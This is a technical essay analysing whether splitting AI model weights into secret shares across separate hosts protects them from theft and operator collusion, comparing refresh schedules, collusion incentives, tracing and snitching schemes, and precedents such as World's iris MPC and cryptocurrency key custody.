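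In both kinds of system, the servers could plausibly share weaknesses. Geoghegan and colleagues warn against storing both servers' unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, which could then combine them. Two servers that both run Janus also share any flaws in it. Jones and Geoghegan write that anyone can build a compatible alternative to Janus and that they hope others will. A split model's hosts may likewise run the same inference software on the same type of GPU. A thief who already has one share has a strong reason to go after the other, so the second break-in may be more likely than the first.

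### How quickly weights lose their value

Three years may be longer than a model's weights need protection. Developers often replace their best models within months, and competitors soon publish models of similar quality that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based this on an index that combines many tests. The average gap on that index was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

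The lag depends on what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the true gap is almost twice what the public ones show. If this applied to the four months, the true lag would be nearly eight. It also mentions that tests may overstate the gap, because people often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

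If the secret has to last only four months, the chance that a thief gets both shares is about 0.03% even without a refresh, which is lower than the chance over three years with a monthly refresh. Over eight months without a refresh, it is 0.11%. A developer that replaced its model every four months would have nine models to protect over three years, and the chance that a thief got both shares of at least one model before it was replaced would be about 0.26%.

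The argument is weaker for misuse than for commercial value. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous when a better model exists. The theft would matter less if an open-weight model had the same abilities, but an average score over many tests doesn't show that such a model exists for each dangerous ability. The developer of an open model might have removed that ability before release. Old weights can be sensitive for other reasons too. For example, the model may have memorised private data during training, or a thief may be able to use the weights to look for attacks that also work on its successor.

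Some developers also want to keep their old models. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping such a promise requires only one safe copy, which the developer can store offline, so the hosts can still erase their shares when they stop offering the model. If they do, a thief who took one share years earlier can never use it.

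The hosts have to keep the shares apart for as long as they offer the model, and afterwards until no matching pair of old shares exists. A developer worried mainly about competitors could accept a leak after a year or so, but one worried about misuse should plan to keep the weights secret for years and refresh the shares.

### When one server stops working

If the Helper in a statistics service is down for a day, the Leader can store the reports and continue later. Geoghegan and colleagues note that a late result may be less useful, but the delay does not necessarily make the system fail. However, it gives a thief more time to collect both shares. If reports wait two weeks instead of one, the chance of a break-in at both servers roughly quadruples.

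Language model users can't wait a day for an answer, and a model split between two hosts stops when either host does. If each host is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are up at once 99.8% of the time, so the service is down for 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one host.

A developer can avoid this by using three hosts, any two of which can recover the weight. Herzberg and colleagues use a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, in which the weight is the value of a straight line at t = 0. For a weight of 3, the line could be 3 + 2t. Hosts 1, 2 and 3 get its values at t = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the weight, while one value alone reveals nothing about the weight.

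To refresh the shares, the hosts add a random line that is 0 at point 0, such as 4t. The shares become 9, 4 and 10 on the clock, and the weight is still 3. Three hosts are also the smallest group that meets Herzberg and colleagues' condition that an attacker controls fewer than half of the hosts. If a host loses its share, the other two can help it recover the share without revealing the weight to it.

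But two shares are also enough for a thief or for two colluding hosts. With the same assumptions as before, the options compare as follows:

| Hosts needed | Time down per year | Theft within three years, no refresh | Theft within three years, monthly refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 17.5 hours | 2.0% | 0.07% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.6 minutes | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 26.3 hours | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

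The 1.6-minute figure holds only if two hosts can carry on immediately when the third fails. Many three-party protocols need messages from all three hosts for every multiplication, so the remaining two would have to switch to a two-party protocol and have suitable random data ready for it.

The developer could also act as the third host, keeping its share in reserve until one of the others fails. It already has the weights, so this would not give any outside company a new partner to collude with. But the developer would need enough machines to do one host's work during every outage, and it might be using outside hosts because it lacks those machines.

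## Whom does the split protect, and what would collusion gain?

A thief has to break into both servers to get both shares, but the two operators already hold them between them. Neither the secret-sharing arithmetic nor refreshing the shares can stop the operators from combining them. They have to weigh what they would gain against what they would risk, and both are very different for reports and for weights.

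### Where the complete copy is

A Firefox user's measurement is readable only on the user's device. Jones and Geoghegan contrast this with ordinary data collection, where raw measurements become a liability as soon as they reach the company's server, because a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. The split protects users from the collector and from both server operators.

Users have little control over this protection, though. They don't choose the operators, have no contract with them and would probably never find out about a leak.

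A model's developer chooses the hosts, can write audits and penalties into their contracts, and has the money to investigate a leak. But it keeps a complete copy of the weights, which it needs for further training and for replacing lost shares. Splitting the weights between hosts doesn't protect that copy.

Suppose again that a thief has a 5% chance per year of breaking into each host. The table shows the chance that a thief gets the whole model within three years, from either the developer or the hosts. The two hosts in the last column refresh their shares every month.

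| Yearly risk at the developer | No outside host | One host with the whole model | Two hosts with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

In both rows, splitting removes nearly all the risk that outside hosting adds. A developer in the first row would still have a 14.3% chance of losing the model, so it should improve its own security first.

### What colluding operators would get

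Two colluding statistics operators can read every report whose shares they both still have, and every new report for as long as they cooperate.

Two colluding hosts get the whole model by exchanging their shares once. Each can then run it without the other, and the developer can't take the copies back.

For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, host B would have to send host A its 8.4 TB of shares. This transfer may be hard to notice because the hosts already exchange a lot of data. In the FuseFSS test, each server sent 0.89 GB for one BERT-base input, so about 9,400 such inputs would produce 8.4 TB. A model with a trillion parameters would produce far more traffic per query.

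If host B saves space by storing a seed instead of its full share, it can collude by sending only the seed. A 32-byte seed can be written as 64 letters and digits, which an employee could read out over the phone.

### When collusion pays

Suppose each operator cares only about money. It colludes if

g > p × L

where g is its part of the gain, p is the probability of detection and L is what it loses if someone detects the collusion. To deter it, L has to be at least g/p.

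The values in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. In its busiest weeks, Divvi Up receives about 64 million reports a day. We assume that each report is worth one cent to the colluders, the weights are worth $1 billion, and two parties share the gain equally.

| | One day's reports | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | $640,000 | $1 billion |
| Gain per party | $320,000 | $500 million |
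| Loss needed if p = 50% | $640,000 | $1 billion |
| Loss needed if p = 10% | $3.2 million | $5 billion |
| Loss needed if p = 1% | $32 million | $50 billion |

A contract could plausibly include a penalty of $3.2 million, but few companies could pay $5 billion. If a host's entire business is worth $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so even if it were certain to be caught, the loss would only cancel out its gain.

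Statistics operators could also collude for longer than a day. At Divvi Up's average load of 29 million reports a week, a year's reports would be worth about $15 million, or $7.5 million per party. But the operators would have to keep cooperating, which gives others more chances to notice. If the chance of detection is 10% each month, the chance over a year is 72%, and a loss of $10.5 million if caught is enough to deter each party. The hosts of a model risk being caught in the exchange only once, although using or selling the copy may expose them later.

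The contrast depends heavily on valuing each report at one cent. Page loading times may be worth even less, but reports of illnesses or clinic visits could be worth much more to a blackmailer or an intelligence service. At $15.63 per report, one day's reports would be worth as much as the weights. Jones and Geoghegan point out that the most useful measurements are often the most sensitive, so a successful statistics service may attract sensitive data.

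The value of the weights is just as uncertain. An equal split may understate each host's gain, because both can use the whole model. If sharing the model didn't reduce its value to either host, each would gain $1 billion, and the loss needed at a 10% chance of detection would double to $10 billion. But the hosts gain only what they couldn't get without colluding. If they could build an imitation worth $600 million from the model's answers, the weights would add only $400 million. Split equally, that gain would require a loss of $2 billion per host. The cost of training the model isn't a reliable measure of the gain either, because a thief may be unable to sell a stolen model openly.

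Reputation can deter operators more than a fine. Divvi Up depends on ISRG's independence, so a proven leak could end the service whatever the legal penalty. A cloud company with $20 billion a year in other sales would lose $5 billion if a quarter of its customers left for a year. Large hosts therefore have more to lose, but if they develop AI models themselves, they also have more use for a competitor's weights.

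A company's calculation is also a poor guide to what its employees would do. An outsider who paid $5 million to one administrator at each host would spend only 1% of what the weights are worth in this example, and would get both shares without the companies colluding.

A government can order the operators to collude instead of paying them. If it has authority over both, it can demand their shares and forbid them to tell anyone, and refusing may harm them more than complying. A court with authority over only one operator can get only that operator's share, which looks like random numbers. Statistics services can get this protection by placing their servers in different countries, but a split model would run very slowly at such distances.

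### Why collusion is hard to detect

Detection is the weakest part of this calculation. If host B gives its shares to host A, host A can work out the weights. If both then keep following the protocol, every later message is the same as it would have been without the leak. The tags that expose tampering don't reveal the leak, because neither host has changed anything.

In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues write that the dealer, who split the secret, can't detect collusion among the shareholders without access to their private communication, and proving it to a court is even harder.

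A stolen copy of the model doesn't identify who leaked it, because the copy looks the same whichever hosts produced it and could also have come from the developer. A leaked share is also weak evidence against the host that held it. For example, if three hosts hold shares on the line 3 + 2t, hosts 1 and 2 have 5 and 7. Together they can work out the line, calculate that host 3 has 9, and leak the 9 to put the blame on host 3. The developer could do the same, because it created all the shares.

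Hosts can also collude without showing each other their shares. They already have software for computing on the shares, so they could run the model and keep those queries out of their records. Two statistics servers could likewise ignore DAP's minimum batch size and compute a total from a single report. Dziembowski and colleagues call this kind of collusion an MPC attack, in which the colluders use secure computation to learn only what interests them.

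### Tracing a share that someone has sold

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises $100 for each server's share. To protect the sellers, the buyer asks only for a disguised version of the share, such as an encrypted one, and builds a "reconstruction box", a program that recovers the secret from enough disguised shares. A server can sell without much fear because the secret's owner could have produced the same disguised share and so can't use it as proof of the sale.

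The solution gives each server something the owner doesn't know. For every binary digit of a server's ordinary share, the owner draws a random string of zeros and ones, called a mask. The server receives another string, L, through a secure computation with the owner. To recover the digit, one counts the positions where both strings have a 1. An even count means 0 and an odd count means 1. For example, the mask 1011 and the string 1101 both have a 1 in two positions, the first and last, so the digit is 0.

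The owner splits the mask among the servers and learns only a fingerprint of L, from which it can't work out L. If the owner can later show L to a judge, L must have come from the server.

To find L, an investigator runs the buyer's box with the seller's disguised share and new shares for the other servers, which let the investigator choose the mask. The digit equals the first digit of L with the mask 1000, the second with 0100, and so on. The box may often be wrong, but Goldreich–Levin decoding can still recover L if the box does noticeably better than guessing.

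The investigator needs the box, the rules for disguising shares and the disguised shares. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the buyer might be an undercover agent, sell this material later or lose it in a police raid. The scheme also requires at least four servers to recover the secret, so it doesn't cover a model split between two hosts.

Its shares are also large. A 64-bit share would become 64 pairs of strings. Even if each string had only 64 bits, which is too short to be secure, the share would take up 1,024 bytes instead of 8. For the trillion-parameter model, each host's storage would grow from 8.4 TB to about 1,100 TB.

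### Smaller shares and smarter boxes

Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a more compact scheme in 2024. It addresses the case where some servers, too few to recover the secret, put their shares into a box that outputs the secret once someone adds the missing shares (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Public Tracing*). *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scheme's shares are only twice as large as the secret and that an investigator has to query the box twice.

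In the version based on Shamir's method, each server's position on the line or curve is secret. A small example shows how two queries can reveal it. The weight is 3, the line is 3 + 2t and host A's position is 5, so its share is 13, or 2 on the clock of eleven. Host A puts its position and share into a box as one point, and the user enters any second point. The box draws a line through the two points and returns the line's value at 0.

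1. The investigator enters the value 0 at position 1, and the box returns 5.
2. The investigator enters the value 1 at position 1, and the box returns 9.
3. The answers differ by 4. A host at position 2 would have caused a difference of 2, and one at position 3 a difference of 7. Only position 5 gives 4, so the share came from host A.

Baghery and colleagues object that a seller could build a box that destroys itself after one query. Their scheme ties each share to its holder's identity and lets buyers check that the share is valid. They assume that nobody would buy a share that fails the check. This may work for keys in a system that refuses unverified shares, but a buyer of model weights can run the model to see whether it works.

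Later work found more ways around tracing. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) report that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the guarantees of all previous schemes, and they propose stronger ones. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) prove an impossibility result for tracing boxes that can remember earlier queries.

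Tracing also doesn't catch two hosts that combine their shares directly, because they don't need a buyer or a box. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan exclude groups large enough to recover the secret on their own. They leave for future work the case where the servers and the buyer recover it through a joint secure computation.

Servers can compute on traceable shares, but it takes a lot of work. The shares in the 2021 scheme don't add up like ordinary ones, so standard MPC doesn't work on them. Goyal and colleagues instead break the calculation into logic gates, which combine two binary digits into one. For each gate, the client prepares a disguised table of the four possible results and splits every entry into traceable shares. The servers then open one entry per gate.

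This protocol assumes that the servers follow the rules during the calculation. The client's preparation also grows with the number of gates. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes thousands of gates, and a language model does billions of multiplications per token, so a developer that prepared the tables for every query would do far more work than running the model itself.

### Making colluders afraid of each other

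Secret sharing with snitching, the method of Dziembowski and colleagues, addresses direct collusion. It makes recovering the secret produce evidence that one colluder can use against another. For two hosts, it works roughly like this:

1. Each host draws a long random number and keeps it secret. The dealer draws a short one, for example with 24 binary digits.
2. The three of them use secure computation to combine the hosts' numbers, attach the dealer's number and calculate a hash, a fingerprint that nobody can reverse except by guessing. They give the hash to a judge, which can be a program on a blockchain that holds a deposit from each host.
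3. They repeat this, for example 128 times. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key made from the first digit of each of its short numbers, then sends the encrypted secret to both hosts.

To recover the secret, the hosts have to combine their long numbers and try short numbers until the hashes match. With these values, they need about a billion attempts on average. A single GPU can calculate that many hashes in about a second, but calculating them by MPC, with the numbers hidden, would be extremely slow. The example is secure if the hosts can calculate at most 134 million hashes by MPC in the time available, about an eighth of what they need.

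So one host has to do the search on its own machine, which requires the combined long number in readable form. It can get that number only with the other host's help. If it sends the number to the judge, the other host loses its deposit. The dealer can't frame a host because it never learns the hosts' long numbers.

The method assumes that the colluders don't fully trust each other. If one organisation controls both hosts, there is no other party to report the collusion. The later collapse of Multichain, a cryptocurrency service, showed that nominally separate key holders can depend on one person.

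Deposits also cost money. If snitching raised the probability of punishment from 10% to 90%, the deposit needed to protect the $1 billion model would fall from $5 billion to about $556 million per host. At 5% interest, each host would still give up about $28 million a year for as long as the weights had to stay secret. Dziembowski and colleagues designed the scheme for secrets that soon become public, such as sealed bids in an auction, where the money is tied up only briefly.

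A bigger obstacle is that a model's hosts have to compute with the weights. With snitching, the hosts hold pieces of a puzzle and an encrypted secret, neither of which they can multiply by a user's input. The definition also treats any joint computation that reveals even part of the secret as cheating, but the hosts of a split model run one for every query. Snitching could protect the key to an encrypted backup, but not the shares used to answer queries.

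It doesn't suit statistics services either. If every browser had to calculate 128 hashes by MPC with both servers, Divvi Up's 64 million reports on a busy day would require more than eight billion hashes. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) have since designed a version in which honest participants don't have to calculate hashes by MPC. It also covers colluders who use a trusted third party, but it still protects a stored secret.

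### Rewarding whoever reports first

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) makes no assumption about how the parties collude. In its simplest scheme, the first party to prove that it knows something significant about the secret gets a reward, and the others pay a penalty. A host that expects its partner to report first therefore has a reason not to collude.

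With two hosts, this works only if both care about the money. If one host works for a government that will cover any penalty, the other can collude with it, report first and collect the reward. With three hosts, any two of which can recover the secret, a report also doesn't show which of the other two took part, so an innocent host may have to pay. Gong and colleagues avoid this with arrangements in which the first reporters identify the rest of their group, but that doesn't hold when any two of three hosts can recover the secret.

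Knowing the secret is weak evidence of collusion when the secret is a model's weights. The developer has a complete copy, so a host could buy the weights from one of the developer's employees and then accuse the other host. A customer can sometimes extract the last layer from the model's answers, and a host with a customer account might recover more by tampering with the calculation. A fair scheme would have to distinguish these cases from an exchange of shares.

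Colluders can also agree on automatic penalties for anyone who reports the others, which *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies as "smart collusion". For example, two hosts could each lock up $1 billion and agree that a host that reports the other loses it. The paper proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against this, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. It also offers a protocol that needs only a small deposit and can withstand smart collusion even if the colluders lock up a deposit about *k* times as large, where *k* is the number of parties needed to recover the secret (two, in the case of two hosts).

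## What do deployments that kept shared secrets for years show?

Statistics servers need each report only briefly, so Divvi Up can't show whether separate organisations can protect a shared secret for years. Two other kinds of system store the same secret for a long time and use it repeatedly. World, formerly Worldcoin, has split the iris scans of millions of people between several operators, and cryptocurrency companies split the keys that control their customers' money.

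### Matching irises in shares

World issues digital IDs meant to prove that each holder is a human who has not signed up before. A device called an orb photographs the person's eyes and turns each iris into an iris code, a string of 12,800 binary digits. A mask of the same length marks which digits are usable, since an eyelash may cover part of the eye. Two codes match if less than a set fraction of the digits usable in both are different.

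The protocol that World adopted comes from Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*. It turns a visible 0 into the number 1, a visible 1 into −1 and a hidden digit into 0. The system then multiplies the two codes position by position and adds up the results, which gives their inner product. Here is an example with six digits:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
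| New code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | hidden | |
| As numbers | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Stored code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | hidden | 1 | |
| As numbers | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Product | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both codes have a visible digit in four positions. They agree in three and differ in one, so their inner product is 3 − 1 = 2. If two codes count as a match when fewer than three eighths of the visible digits differ, the inner product must be more than a quarter of the number of visible positions. A quarter of four is 1, so these two codes match.

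Three servers, called nodes, do this calculation on shares. They use Shamir's method, where each node has one point on a line and the secret is the line's value at 0. The nodes can multiply two hidden numbers without a Beaver triple, as this example on the clock of eleven shows:

| | Value | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number, on the line 3 + 2t | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second number, on the line 2 + t | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
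| Product of the two shares | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Multiplying two lines gives a curve whose value at 0 is the product of the two secrets. Three points determine this curve. Its value at 0 is three times node 1's result, minus three times node 2's, plus node 3's, which gives 12 − 18 + 1 = −5, or 6 on the clock. Each node can add up all 12,800 of its products before sending anything, so a whole inner product takes no more traffic than a single multiplication.

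The threshold test is slower because it compares hidden numbers, which takes many rounds of messages. In the test by Bloemen and colleagues, these comparisons took 1.57 of the 1.94 seconds.

In the last step of the published protocol, the nodes combine all the answers into one bit, which is 1 if any stored code matches. This hides which code matched. The software that World used in 2024 left out this step, according to Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024), so it presumably produced a separate yes or no for each comparison.

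Even so, this is much safer than revealing the distance between two codes, as World's first version did. Anyone who could submit made-up codes and see the exact distances could recover a stored code in about 12,800 queries by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the distance rose or fell. *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) reports that World's 2025 version avoids revealing distances.

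### Four billion comparisons or 50 million

Bloemen and colleagues gave each of the three parties eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. To allow for differences in how the picture was taken, the system tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each eye, so one person's sign-up involves 62 codes. The team matched 32 people at once against about 4.2 million stored codes, making 4.29 billion comparisons per second.

The deployed system's figure is 86 times lower than the test's. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* quotes World as claiming 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" per second. Each node has eight H100s, as in the test, so the hardware doesn't explain the difference.

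World may be counting pairs of people instead of pairs of codes. Comparing one new person with one stored person takes 62 code comparisons, so 4.29 billion code comparisons would cover 69 million pairs of people. Slower connections or spare capacity could explain the gap between 69 million and 50 million. This is a guess, based on how slow the system would otherwise be. The Austrian company TACEO, which helped design the protocol, puts the number of World users at nearly 18 million. If the 50 million were pairs of codes, checking one new person against all those users would take 22 seconds. If they were pairs of people, the system could check almost three new people per second, which is closer to the design target of ten.

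World's protocol also does far more arithmetic than any system that runs a language model on shares. Each comparison takes one inner product for the codes and one for the masks, so the test system did about 110 trillion multiplications per second. FuseFSS needs about 0.45 trillion multiplications to run LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens, which takes it 8.9 seconds. Per GPU, World's protocol multiplied roughly 180 times as fast as FuseFSS.

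Part of the reason is that three nodes, of which at least two are honest, don't need a dealer or gigabytes of random data. A split language model could use three hosts too. But the iris system has two other advantages that a language model doesn't:

- All the comparisons are independent, so the nodes can do them side by side and need only about 40 rounds of messages for the whole batch. Even the small language model BERT-base needs over a thousand, because its layers have to run one after another.
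- A GPU that has loaded a stored code can compare it with all 1,984 new codes. When a language model writes an answer, it uses each weight only once per token, so the GPUs spend much of their time loading weights unless the hosts process many users' queries together.

World's developers may also be able to skip most of the comparisons. Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a planned version that arranges the codes in a graph and compares a new code with only some of them. This version would occasionally miss a duplicate.

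### How close together the nodes are

Ha, Hanrot and colleagues (2026) report in *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* that each party in the iris system's test transferred 81 GB in about two seconds. At 1 GB per second, that would take 81 seconds. Bloemen and colleagues used links of up to 400 GB per second and expected the nodes to be in the same data centre.

Ha and colleagues object that putting the machines in one place makes it harder to trust that the operators don't collude. They work for CryptoLab, which develops a competing technology, but Least Authority, a firm hired by World's developer, raised the same concern. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for AI, because separate organisations may have to communicate over long distances.

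World's operators are based on three continents, but their machines are probably close together, whoever controls them. If the deployed system compares 50 million pairs of people per second, each node has to transfer about 30 GB per second, which would be very expensive between continents.

### Who runs World's nodes

The Worldcoin Foundation announced in May 2024 that it had moved its iris codes to a secret-shared system and deleted the old database. The codes have therefore been secret-shared for about two and a half years, but the operators have been independent of World for less time than that.

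In November 2024, Least Authority reported that World was moving from two nodes to three and that any two could recover the codes. The Worldcoin organisation and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, operated two of the nodes and had not yet chosen an operator for the third. These two closely connected organisations could have rebuilt the whole database together. All three nodes were to run on Amazon's cloud.

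By June 2025, neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity ran a node, according to Biometric Update. It names four operators:

- the blockchain company Nethermind
- the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany
- the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST)
- a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley

The published protocol has only three parties, so one of the four may be a reserve. UTEC, a Peruvian university, joined as a partner in September 2025, according to *Worldcoin Advances Quantum-Secure AMPC with UTEC Peru* (2025), but a partner doesn't necessarily run a node.

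TACEO has since launched its own network, with nodes in the US, Europe and Asia. The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* lists Nethermind and the Czech Technical University among the network's operators. But TACEO describes identity matching on this network as still "in active integration", so these operators may not be the ones protecting the iris database.

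Changing the operators helps only if the previous ones erased their shares. If Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity both kept their shares from the same period, they could still rebuild the codes of everyone who had signed up by then. The codes got new shares when the system moved from two nodes to three, but World does not appear to have published a schedule for refreshing them. This matters more for irises than for most secrets, because people can't change their eyes.

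### What the audits covered

Least Authority audited the matching protocol three times. In the first audit, *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024), it found that the design had no formal specification or security proof. In the second, it found no errors in how World had implemented the algorithms, but there was still no exact specification. It finished the third, *Audit of SMPC Protocol 3rd Review* (2025), that February.

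In the second audit, Least Authority also warned that one malicious node would be enough to compromise World's protocol, which is semi-honest. An intruder could turn an honest operator's node into a malicious one, so a breach of the least secure server could compromise the whole system. Least Authority did not examine the machines or their configuration, which determine how separate the nodes are in practice.

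World's developers looked into protection against malicious nodes, but the deployed protocol stayed semi-honest. TACEO's *MPC for Iris Code Uniqueness* estimates that one common method of protection would increase traffic about eightfold for 16-bit numbers.

So far, no leak from the nodes is publicly known, but collusion between two operators would be hard to detect.

Ha and colleagues propose instead that servers store the irises under homomorphic encryption and match them while encrypted. The operators would secret-share only the decryption key, so they would be guarding a key, as cryptocurrency companies already do. Each operator would send a few hundred kilobytes instead of 81 GB, so the operators could be far apart. In a test with eight consumer GPUs, the method compared 32 eyes with about 115,000 stored codes in 1.8 seconds. Bloemen and colleagues used a database 37 times larger.

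### Signing with a split key

A cryptocurrency key is typically a 32-byte number. Whoever has it can sign a transfer of the money it controls, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Threshold signing lets several parties produce a signature from their shares without ever assembling the key.

It works as follows for Schnorr signatures, one of the common types. The main part of a signature is the number

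s = k + e × x

where x is the key, k is a random number that the parties draw for this signature, and e is a public number calculated from the message and a disguised version of k. Since e is public, each party can multiply its share of the key by it without help. On the clock of eleven, with e = 4:

| | Value | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key x | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Random number k | 6 | 2 | 4 |
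| s = k + 4x | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Anyone can check the 7 against the public version of the key, but the 7 doesn't reveal the key, because k could have been any number.

This protection fails if the parties use the same k twice. If e is 5 for the next message, s is 6 + 15 = 21, or 10 on the clock. An outsider can subtract the first signature from the second and get 10 − 7 = 3, which is the key. Symbolic Software's *2PC-MPC in Rust* (2024) reports a critical flaw in a library for joint signing that involved reusing the random number.

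A signature can hide the key completely because it only has to pass a check, and it passes with any random number k. A language model's answer has to be useful, so the hosts can't mask it with a random number that the user never removes.

Another common type of signature, ECDSA, requires the parties to multiply a few hidden numbers, which is still a tiny amount of work compared with running a neural network. Nagravision's *Audit of CGGMP21* (2023) examined an ECDSA library for the custody company Dfns. The library lets the parties do part of the work before they know the message.

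### Multichain

The Multichain project moved assets between blockchains, and several nodes shared its keys. It collapsed in July 2023. The team explained what had happened in a statement that Binance republished.

Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. When the team contacted the node operators, it learned that their access to the servers had been revoked. The servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account", according to a passage quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), and nobody else on the team could log in to it. The police also took his computers, phones and hardware wallets, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*.

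About $130 million left the project on 6 and 7 July. The team called the transfer abnormal and said it did not know who was responsible. On 9 and 10 July, Zhaojun's sister moved about another $107 million to wallets she controlled, which the team described as an attempt to save the money. Police arrested her on 13 July. These amounts come from Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, but Crowdfund Insider reported in its headline that the sister might hold $220 million.

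The team's account doesn't establish how the $130 million left. But someone who controls a cloud account can usually copy the disk of every server in it, so that person could have collected all the shares without breaking any cryptography. The node operators couldn't have prevented this, and once they lost access, they couldn't shut the nodes down either.

A developer who splits a model could make the same mistake. Two hosts may have different names and contracts while one person pays for both accounts or can reset both passwords. An audit of the protocol's code would not find this, so the developer would have to check who owns the accounts and machines. Least Authority's audit of World's protocol did not cover that.

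### Do custody systems refresh their shares?

A cryptocurrency key may control the same money for years, so share refresh would suit it well. Replacing a few 32-byte shares takes almost no computing resources. But published evidence that custody companies do this regularly is hard to find.

Software exists to change which parties hold shares of a key. HashCloak (2025) audited a system for Schnorr signatures with a quorum change protocol, which gives a new group of parties new random shares of the same key. The new group may overlap with the old one. The audit describes what the protocol can do, but not how often anyone runs it.

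When Nagravision audited Dfns's library in 2023, the library had no way to refresh the shares of keys that a subset of the parties can use. NEAR, a blockchain whose nodes jointly sign transactions for other blockchains, publishes its changes of operators. In these records, alinush counted eight operators, two of them apparently affiliated with NEAR, and found no case where the shares were refreshed while the group stayed the same.

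Resharing can also go wrong. Trail of Bits reviewed Charon, software that lets several machines share a blockchain key, and found that replacing the whole group at once produced invalid shares and that new members did not properly check what the old ones sent them. If no backup exists, a mistake like this can make a key permanently unusable. It would do less harm to a model's developer, which keeps its own copy of the weights.

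Auditors also regularly find problems in the ordinary operation of these systems. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One MPC Chain Signatures* (2025) lists 15 issues, seven of medium severity. In one, the software passed secrets to a program in a way that might let other programs on the same machine see them.

In one respect, key custody is better evidence than World's database. A thief who wants the money has to move it, and everyone can see that on the blockchain. If a key has controlled a large sum for years and the money is still there, probably nobody has been able to steal the key. A thief can use iris codes or model weights in private, so years without a visible theft are much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen them.

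### How the cases compare

The figures in this table assume that the iris database holds data on both eyes of 18 million people. The values of a report and of the weights are the illustrative ones used earlier.

| | DAP report | World's iris database | Cryptocurrency key | Weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | A few numbers | About 115 GB with masks | 32 bytes | 2.1 TB |
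| How long it must last | Until the servers have added it up | A lifetime | As long as it controls money | Months to years |
| Value | One cent | Unknown, but nobody can replace an iris | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Output per use | Part of one total | Match or no match | One signature | Hundreds of tokens of text |
| Computation per use | One addition and a short check | About 30 trillion multiplications and 1.1 billion comparisons | A few operations | About a trillion multiplications per token, in many layers |
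| Who picks the operators | The organisation that wants the data | World | The custody company or project | The developer |

World's system is the closest to a split model in size. Each iris code and its mask take about 51 KB at every node, so 18 million people would need 1.8 TB per node, over a fifth of the 8.4 TB that each host of the large model would store. Eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory, so the nodes must have more hardware than in 2025, use a more compact format or not hold all 18 million people's codes. World has shown that organisations can store at least hundreds of gigabytes, and possibly terabytes, in shares, use them every day and hand them to new operators, and that GPUs can do a large amount of arithmetic on hidden numbers.

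The deployment has not shown that this works for a long chain of dependent steps. Its yes-or-no outputs also reveal far less than a model's answers do. Someone who wants to ask it many questions has to go through the orb, while a model's customers can send whatever they like.

Key custody is the better precedent for protecting something valuable, because thieves have an obvious reason to try. But a key is easier to protect than model weights. The parties can check a 32-byte secret with methods that would be far too slow for a trillion weights, they can be on different continents, and they can produce any number of correct signatures without revealing anything about the key. Multichain shows that even key custody fails if the parties aren't actually independent.

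No case has a secret of terabytes, high commercial value, deep computation and long outputs all at once. The strengths of World and the custody systems can't simply be combined. World reached its speed by assuming that every node follows the protocol and by using connections that practically require the machines to be close together. Custody systems can use stricter protocols and place machines farther apart because they compute so little. A developer who wanted World's speed for a secret worth as much as the largest cryptocurrency keys would have to trust every node to follow the protocol, even though the incentive to cheat would be greatest there.
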